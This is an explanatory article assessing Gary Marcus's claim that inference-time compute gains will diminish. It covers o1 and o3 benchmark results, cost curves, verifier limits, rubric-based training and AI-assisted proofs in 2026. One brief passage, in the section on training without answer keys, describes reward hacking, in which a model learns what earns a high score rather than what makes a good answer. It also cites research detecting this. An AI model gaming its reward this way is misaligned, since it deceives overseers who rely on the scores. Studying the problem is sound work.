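# Gary Marcus's claim that inference-time compute scaling will also hit diminishing returns

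## What inference-time compute is, and what Marcus said about it

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that answers some hard questions better when it computes for longer before replying. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks perform badly on cases unlike their training data. He predicted that scaling up inference-time compute would hit diminishing returns, as he thought scaling up training already had. He made this prediction in parts, mostly in his Substack newsletter, between September 2024 and February 2025.

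### The old scaling and the new

The old way is pretraining scaling: training a model on more text, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and more computation. Its best-known description comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as each ingredient grew. For training compute C, spent in the best proportions, they fitted

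L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. The exponent is tiny. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. So pretraining always had diminishing returns in the ordinary sense of the phrase. What made the curve valuable was its regularity, since a company could estimate what a bigger training run would buy before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend, though they wrote that it must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero.

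By late 2024 progress from this source had slowed. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the slowdown to the expense and the limited supply of human-written text. Toby Ord observed in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that models much larger than GPT-4 had not yet appeared. Developers kept training larger models, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

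That extra computation takes two forms. In one, the model makes a single long attempt. It writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and uses each step to produce the next, so it can break a problem into parts, catch a mistake or try another approach. Users could already get some of this by prompting an ordinary model to work step by step, but developers train reasoning models to do it. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) explains that reasoning models also differ in keeping their thinking separate from their answer, and that their developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers. That only works if there is a way to check which answers are correct, and much of Marcus's argument depends on this condition.

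The other form draws many samples, meaning complete attempts at the same question, and keeps one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list the usual ways of choosing: a majority vote, a run of each candidate program on tests, or a model acting as judge. They also give a simple piece of accounting:

P(final answer right) = P(at least one sample right) × P(choosing a right one, given that there is one)

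Drawing more samples can only help the first factor. The second depends on the verifier, which is anything that separates right answers from wrong ones, and having more wrong candidates may make that harder. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) points out that a system can also combine the two forms by drawing many long chains and voting among them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had trained o1's chain of thought by large-scale reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose with both the compute used for that training and the compute used for answering. OpenAI plotted both relationships for only one test, the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. The compute axis was logarithmic, so a steady climb means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.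 OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this method differed substantially from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them.

On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The newer o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. A version of o1 trained further on programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI's system picked the submissions using tests and a scoring function, while random picks would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no picking, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line, so the samples did include good programs and the difficulty was finding them.

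OpenAI's own figures show that the gains were uneven. On graduate-level science questions, single-sample accuracy rose from 60% with GPT-4o to 93% with o1 in physics, but only from 62% to 69% in biology. Voting among 64 samples added nine points on the AIME but less than one point on the science questions overall. People comparing anonymous replies preferred the preview version of o1 by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. Still, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of a broad multiple-choice test, so the improvement extended beyond mathematics and code, though it was smaller there.

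OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, and did not describe the training data, so Marcus and everyone else outside the company had to guess how much each factor contributed to the gain. In a launch-day statement that appears in *o1* (2024), a reference page on the model, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that o1 thinks for seconds and that the company aimed for hours, days, even weeks. Brown granted that costs would rise, but asked what one would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

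### Marcus's statements, September 2024 to February 2025

Marcus had questioned scaling before o1 was released. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, he wrote that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, that predicting words was not a measure of comprehension, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". In November 2024, after the investor Marc Andreessen and a press report on OpenAI's next model had both described slowing gains, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that the field had reached that point.

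Marcus's first post on o1, written in September 2024 after the model's release, hardly mentioned scaling. Most of it was about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called the model "still flawed, still limited". In a parenthesis, Marcus observed that o1 seemed to rely heavily on synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by machines, and that such data may be easier to make in some fields than in others. He gave the example of parts of mathematics, where o1 did best. He repeated this observation about synthetic data for months.

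Marcus made the prediction in November, after Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a speech on the 19th that addressed the debate over whether scaling had hit a wall. In the transcript, Microsoft's *Ignite KEY01* (2024), Nadella calls scaling laws empirical observations, not physical laws, and welcomes some scepticism. He then points to "the emergence of a new scaling law" in inference-time compute, with o1 as the example. Marcus replied in a post titled "A new AI scaling law shell game", in which he told readers to keep their hands on their wallets and gave three reasons.

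One of Marcus's objections was that the new scaling laws were also empirical generalisations: "Like the first generalization, the new ones will eventually run out." Nadella had just described such laws in nearly the same way, and Kaplan and colleagues had written in 2020 that their own curve must flatten, so the disagreement was about how soon the gains would shrink and how much that mattered. Marcus also objected that inference-time compute was expensive, because it "by definition" uses more processor time, and unreliable, because OpenAI's own results showed that it helped on some problems and not others. He guessed that it worked best in closed domains with plenty of reliable synthetic data. His remaining complaint was that "scaling" had lost its meaning. He wrote that it used to let a company predict a model's performance from data and compute, and now meant hoping for an improvement of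 unknown size.

That last complaint is partly right. OpenAI had published nothing for o1 with the range of the 2020 curves, only a plot for one exam. But the 2020 curves predicted loss, not how well a model does at useful tasks, and Marcus had made that objection himself in 2022. His post makes the old laws sound stronger than they were. It also briefly offers the closest thing to a mechanism for his prediction. He wrote that a language model is "inherently blind to factuality", and that running it for longer does not change that. If so, extra time should help most where something outside the model supplies the facts, such as a test suite or a proof checker, which is roughly where he guessed it would.

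On 20 December OpenAI demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, and some admirers took it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Marcus replied the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive", including a large advance on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test devised by the researcher François Chollet. But he objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show, that almost no outsiders had tested the model, that it was "insanely expensive" (he cited an estimate of $1,000 a call), and that everything shown was mathematics, coding or puzzles. He had seen "zero evidence" that o3 worked reliably on open-ended problems. He wrote that passing Chollet's test might be necessary for AGI but was not sufficient, and added, "I am not saying we will never get AGI." He did not repeat his prediction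 of diminishing returns in the essay. In a follow-up, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, he complained that OpenAI had trained o3 on public examples of the puzzles and had not published a score for a version without that training.

Around New Year, Marcus published 25 forecasts for 2025, sorted by confidence. In *Review of past predictions*, he was highly confident that AGI would not arrive that year. With medium confidence, he expected few companies to adopt o3 widely, because of its price and how robust it was for that price. With low confidence, he suggested that the year might bring models like o1 that were "quite good" where developers could create high-quality synthetic data but only a little better than GPT-4 elsewhere. None of the 25 forecasts included a time by which extra computation would stop helping.

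Marcus's tone was slightly milder in February 2025. Looking back on his 2022 essay in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he allowed that test-time compute was working to some degree, "for a while, anyway", and counted the need for a new technique as a point in his favour. He made his fullest statement on 19 February in the business magazine Fortune, in response to a run of news, above all the release of Grok 3. This model from Elon Musk's xAI had 15 times the compute of its predecessor and still made elementary mistakes. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) returned to Nadella's speech, which he misdated to December, and conceded that Nadella was right "to some degree". He wrote that extra computing time would keep helping "at least for a while", though perhaps only for certain kinds of problem.

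But Marcus thought inference-time compute was probably not enough to rescue generative AI. He argued that companies kept demonstrating the same mathematics and coding benchmarks, likely because they can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields but not in the open-ended world. He said the newest systems still made things up, and cited errors that he and the mathematician Daniel Litt had found in research tools from xAI and OpenAI. The systems also remained expensive to run, so he expected customers who paid more and still got errors to be disappointed.

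### Four claims in one

These statements contain four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. The returns to inference-time compute will run out.
2. The method costs too much for what it delivers.
3. It works mainly in verifiable domains, fields such as mathematics and coding where a machine can check an answer cheaply and reliably.
4. It will not bring AGI.

The claim that returns will run out is the hardest to test, because Marcus gave no date or threshold for it. "Eventually" is compatible with any amount of progress in the meantime. "Run out" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each further gain takes more compute than the last, which OpenAI had already shown in September 2024 by plotting compute on a logarithmic axis. It could also mean that the curve goes flat, but that may be true of one model and not the next. A model may stop improving after an hour of computation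 while its successor, trained with more reinforcement learning, keeps improving for a day. Marcus was attacking an industry's strategy, so the fair test is probably whether successive models keep improving, but a flat curve for one model would still be some evidence for his claim.

By definition, a model that computes for longer uses more processor time than the same model answering at once. That alone does not show whether a cheap model given more time can beat an expensive one, what the same answer will cost a year later, or whether the answer is worth the money. On the last question, Marcus compared o3's cost with the wages of ordinary people solving puzzles, while Brown was thinking of the value of a cancer drug.

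Marcus's reason for distinguishing verifiable domains was that developers can make reliable training material for mathematics but not for most of life. The accounting by Yang and colleagues suggests a second reason, which applies when the model answers. Many samples are of little use to someone who cannot pick out the right one. One reason could hold without the other, because a model might learn habits on checkable problems, such as going back over its own steps, and apply them to questions that no machine can check. Neither o1's published results nor the o3 demonstration settled whether that happens.

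ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's test, described a new narrative that scaling up test-time compute would lead to AGI. Marcus denied that it would be enough, though he accepted at the end of the Fortune article that scaling "may be part of the solution". In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he said that a better idea would turn up at some point, perhaps the next day, perhaps in a decade or more. Impressive results from reasoning models therefore do not refute him on this point unless they amount to AGI, which depends on how AGI is defined. In the o3 essay he complained that almost nobody announcing AGI would define it, and he pointed to definitions and offers of wagers he had published from 2022 onwards, which are easier to hold him to than "eventually".

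## What extra thinking time buys, and what it costs

Marcus's prediction of diminishing returns could mean that each extra unit of compute improves scores less than the one before, that scores level off, or that the gains stop being worth the money. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ties each meaning to a different quantity: the slope of the score against spending, the score at which that slope becomes negligible, and the value of the score minus its cost. A model's gains can shrink from its first second of thinking and still not reach zero after a week. Whether a week of thinking is worth the money depends on how the answer will be used.

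### Why a straight line means exponential cost

Many measurements of inference-time compute roughly fit the formula

score = a + b · log₂(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that each doubling adds. Solved for compute, it becomes

compute = 2^((score − a) / b)

Suppose a model scores 40% for $1 and gains five points each time spending doubles. It reaches 45% for $2, 50% for $4 and 80% for $256. Going from 75% to 80% costs an extra $128, as much as it cost to reach 75%.

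In a January 2025 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the usual way of drawing this curve makes it look better than it is. Most people know logarithmic charts from Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress. On OpenAI's chart for o1, the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means steady progress from exponentially more compute. Ord called these "log-x charts" and noted that brute force produces similar ones. *Large Language Monkeys* ran ordinary models on the same problems up to thousands of times and kept the best solution, and its curves also looked straight between about 20% and 80%. The shape of o1's curve therefore could not show that o1 did anything more sophisticated than make repeated attempts. Ord guessed that it did, but he wanted to see a steeper line or a higher ceiling than brute force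 gives.

How bad these shrinking gains are depends partly on what one counts. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that vendors charge for.) The tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If a test contains about as many one-hour tasks as two-hour and four-hour ones, each doubling of the token budget brings about the same number of new tasks within reach, so the score rises in a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in the score then requires doubling the budget, but a task twice as long costs only about twice as much, as it would with human labour.

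Percentage-point gains can also be misleading near 100%. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Someone who needs reliable answers may care more about how often the error rate halves than about percentage points gained.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's demonstration of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 is the best-known example of the curve. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings. The preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute.

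The 172-fold increase in compute is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 1.6 points. The error rate fell by roughly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Two measurements are too few to show whether the gain per doubling was shrinking. If halving the errors again took another 172-fold increase, each puzzle would cost about $780,000 at the price ARC Prize now uses, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people.

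Published estimates of what the 1,024-sample run did cost go from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per puzzle. The number of tokens is the same in all of them. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so everyone borrowed the price of another model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure for the six-sample setting on 400 public puzzles: $6,677, which works out at about $60 per million tokens, the rate for o1. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the rate for o1-pro, ten times higher. Its co-founder Mike Knoop explained in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* that o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 rate of o3-pro. Applying each rate to the published token counts gives these costs:

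| Borrowed price | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The big run was a terrible way to solve puzzles at any of these prices, and Marcus was right to call it insanely expensive. But compute alone did not produce the score. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and ARC Prize argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have matched o3's results.

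### The dispute over the demonstration

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training and scores models on others, and Marcus accepted that this was within the test's rules. But he objected that people do not need hundreds of examples, and that viewers of the demonstration could easily have thought o3 had no such training. He also complained that the charts left out rival results, including one from Jacob Andreas's lab at MIT that fell about halfway between o1 and o3.

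The dispute got worse in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% with reasoning effort (how much it may think) set to low and 53% with it set to medium. At high effort, it mostly timed out and answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the easier puzzles tended to be answered first. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the fraudulent blood-testing company.

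The comparison with Theranos goes too far. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less compute available and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize could not rerun the December model, so it did not show that the December score was false. Marcus is right on the narrower point that customers could not buy what OpenAI had demonstrated four months earlier. It is also unclear how much the training on puzzles helped. That matters less for the question of diminishing returns, because the six-sample and 1,024-sample runs used the same model with the same training, and the 11.8-point gap between their scores came with the extra compute.

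### Flat curves and wasted thinking

There is good evidence that individual models reach a plateau. Ord's December 2025 post, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examines a METR chart of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The chart shows each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Every agent's time horizon rose quickly at first and then stalled as its budget grew. Part of the stall was an artefact, because some models didn't submit their answers until the budget had nearly gone. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also reports that reasoning models' scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

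The UK institute ran the broadest test of newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models, allowing them between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. On the five tests outside hacking, that was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, or more. Every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual allowance, but scores on hard mathematics, command-line tasks, expert questions and hacking kept rising well beyond it. In some runs, the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, which real users often cannot do.

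Newer models also gained more from a large budget than older ones. AISI estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Task length grew sevenfold while the budget grew twentyfold, so the gains were shrinking but still well above zero. Plateaus seem specific to a particular model and kind of task, and later models have often moved them. That is the strongest evidence against reading Marcus's prediction as a claim that the whole method is about to stall.

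Some extra thinking is wasted. On puzzles that the released o3 solved at both medium and high effort, ARC Prize found that high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, though this does not show that length caused the mistakes, since hard puzzles can lead to both. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Google's Gemini 3. Its Pro version solved one puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while its Deep Think mode used 138,000 on the same one.

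Longer thinking can also hurt performance. McFadyen and colleagues cite Gema and colleagues (2025) as evidence of this, and they limited their own models to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, reportedly peaks there. But scores on the same exam kept improving when the models could make many calls, submit an answer, and then revise it or start again. The models therefore benefited from much more reasoning in total than was useful in a single call.

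### The falling price of a fixed score

The comparisons so far keep the model fixed and increase the budget, but we can also track how the cost of reaching a given score changes over time. Ord expected compute costs to fall about fourfold a year through better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap between o3's cost and a person's would take about five years. His best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's top score at the same cost as a person in less than six years.

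In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared this with the roughly $4,500 per puzzle that a score of 88% had cost a year earlier. The price per puzzle had fallen about 390-fold in a year, to within two or three times what ARC Prize had paid people.

The figure of 390 slightly overstates the improvement, because the starting point was so wasteful. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a bit less than half as much as o3's six-sample setting and scored 15 points higher, which is a large but less dramatic improvement. The starting price was also a borrowed figure. Finally, Chollet and colleagues warn of new forms of contamination in the best models' results, in which a model may have learned about a test during training even when the scored puzzles are private.

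Broader measurements show prices falling more slowly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the cost of running models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how the price of a given score changed. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and about twelvefold on competition mathematics. For software engineering they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out the possibility that the price didn't fall. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between vendors.

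Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar figure. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly five to ten times a year. For example, in April 2025 the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score. Each token cost more, but the total price had fallen by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI had earlier published much faster rates, from 9 to 900 times a year, but it now considers them poor evidence here because they leave out the long outputs of reasoning models. Chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year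 since 2023.

One reason to discount these rates somewhat is that developers often train cheap models to imitate expensive ones, and Epoch AI grants that such models tend to be more brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in use. Still, even if prices fell only fivefold a year, a $50,000 answer would cost $400 after three years. The price of an answer at launch is therefore a lasting objection only for customers who always want answers from the newest models.

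### The rising price of the best score

Customers who want the model with the highest score face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. This can happen even as compute gets cheaper. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain takes a hundred times more of it, the record costs ten times more. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending. The share was much smaller on mathematics and software, so spending alone doesn't account for the records. The evidence on record-holders is thin, with only five to seven such models per test.

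Ord asked whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people. He calculated an hourly rate for each model by dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon, and compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most efficient point and $13 where its curve began to flatten. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use of agents will fall increasingly behind the headline results.

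Ord's hourly rates are probably too high. The cost on METR's chart is a cap on what an agent may spend on any one task. The cap has to be large enough for the longest tasks the agent solves, because those successes help raise its time horizon, but a typical task near the horizon uses much less. Dividing the cap by the horizon therefore overstates the rate, and by different amounts for different models, which could create a false trend. Ord also warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on o1 and might be several times too high. Total spending per task at the frontier has clearly risen, but much of that may be because the tasks are longer. Whether an hour's worth of work has become more expensive is much less certain.

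### What a costly run can be worth

o3 cost far more than a person's wage for solving the same puzzle. The comparison changes when the answer is valuable and no person has found it, because nobody can then buy it from a person at any hourly rate. METR points to Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the problem, and reported how the chance of solving it varied with test-time compute.

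The cost of such discoveries includes the runs that find nothing. METR describes a simple way to account for them, which is to divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt at a hard problem costs $100,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs about $1 million. That would be an absurd price for solving a coloured-grid puzzle, but it could be cheap for the cancer drug Noam Brown had in mind.

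## Does it work only where answers can be checked?

Noam Brown suggested that a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might justify a huge computing bill. A computer can check a formally written proof in hours or days, whereas testing a drug takes years of trials in patients. Marcus expected inference-time compute to help mainly with problems like the proof. Most of the evidence on whether he was right dates from 2026.

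Checking answers matters both in training, when a developer rewards reasoning that led to right answers, and at answer time, when a system picks one of many samples. A field can have a check for one purpose and not the other. For example, a developer can use old exams with answer keys for training, but no key exists for a question that nobody has answered.

### Why more samples can't make up for a bad verifier

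Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k samples is right is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, a hundred samples include a right answer 63% of the time, and 300 samples do so 95% of the time. With a perfect verifier to pick out the right answer, the system is right just as often.

Now let the verifier pass every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, about 100 are right, and they all pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 495 pass too. So an accepted answer is right about 100 times in 595, or 17% of the time. With f for the share of wrong answers that pass, the formula is

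P(right, given accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The formula does not include k, the number of tries, so more tries do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. After 100 tries the system has almost certainly found an answer that passes, but that answer is wrong five times in six. A better verifier that cuts f, the share of wrong answers it passes, from 5% to 0.1% raises the chance that an accepted answer is right from 17% to 91%. A better model with a p of 50% raises it to 95%, even with the original verifier.

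The argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. To test it, the researchers had ordinary language models write many programs for each task in two collections of simple programming tasks. They then took the programs that passed a short set of tests and ran them on a much longer set. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the short set and fail the long one. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned fractions into whole numbers. The short set missed the mistake because it used only whole numbers. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

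Bugs that tests miss also do damage. Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a faulty program that passed the tests at four times the benefit of a correct one. With that weighting, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if compute was free. Drawing more made the results worse because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard tasks that remained, a passing program was more likely to be wrong. For some models, the best number was much higher when bugs were given little weight.

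This is a better argument for diminishing returns than any Marcus had published, but it is narrower. Stroebl and colleagues studied repeated sampling by existing models and explicitly left out the kind of training that produced o1. That training can raise p. The 17% also applies only if the system accepts any answer that passes. If it collected many passing answers and the wrong ones all differed, the right one might still win a vote. Voting is little use for essays or programs, though, because two good ones are rarely identical.

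### Training without an answer key

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For fields without answer keys, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each question. An answer key is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. On a medical question, one criterion might be that the reply names the most likely diagnosis, and another that it warns about a dangerous symptom. A second language model scores the reply against the list.

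*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones beat using either alone. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising bogus steps that happen to end in the right answer.

The weak point is the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites several studies in which a single model judge favoured answers because of their position or length and gave different scores on different runs. Panels of judges do somewhat better. A model in training may also learn what earns a high score instead of what makes a good answer. Researchers call this reward hacking and have studied it in papers such as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

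So developers can train reasoning without exact checks, which rules out the strictest reading of Marcus's argument. But a model judge is a verifier whose f is well above zero, so training against it also rewards the wrong answers that pass. Training seems to become gradually less effective as the check gets less reliable, rather than stopping at the boundary Marcus drew.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

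Mathematics is at the top of that slope because it has proof checkers. In Lean, the most popular one, a proof is code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Apart from rare bugs in the checker, f is zero, so one valid proof among a million invalid ones is enough.

The first of three major results that autumn concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, was to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents did the work, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026),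 the agents had their proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

That order of events suggests that Lean confirmed the proof but did not guide the search for it. People did influence the choice of target, since OpenAI set its agents on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disputes OpenAI's credit. Buckmaster says the company sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

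The second result was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n on-off switches must be set to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2^n possible settings, and the hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

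OpenAI and Anthropic both had their proofs checked in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem in the file, but leaves people to check that this theorem is the one in the paper. At Anthropic, AI models made that comparison. OpenAI's file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, though one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found a similar gap in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, where the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The theorem still stands, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written argument.

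The third result was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof written as 17 million lines of Lean. He did not release a version for human readers, because Claude's attempts at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, which settled whether the file stated the right theorem, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

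In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that, as of 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. This supports Marcus's case, because even in mathematics, where the models were at their best, people could rely on them more when their results had been checked exactly.

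### Marcus's replies

Marcus wrote the first of his two replies after OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 6 October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, its training data or its failure rate. He wrote that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever", and he thought it was impossible to tell which. His complaint about the failure rate is fair, because a list of solved problems is little evidence of reliability unless one knows how many others the model tried.

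In his second reply, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided Claude extensively, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have produced the proof alone. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have no equivalent library. Marcus added that, as he had predicted in 2024, "verifiable methods have helped more with math than with other domains". He compared the proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he described as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

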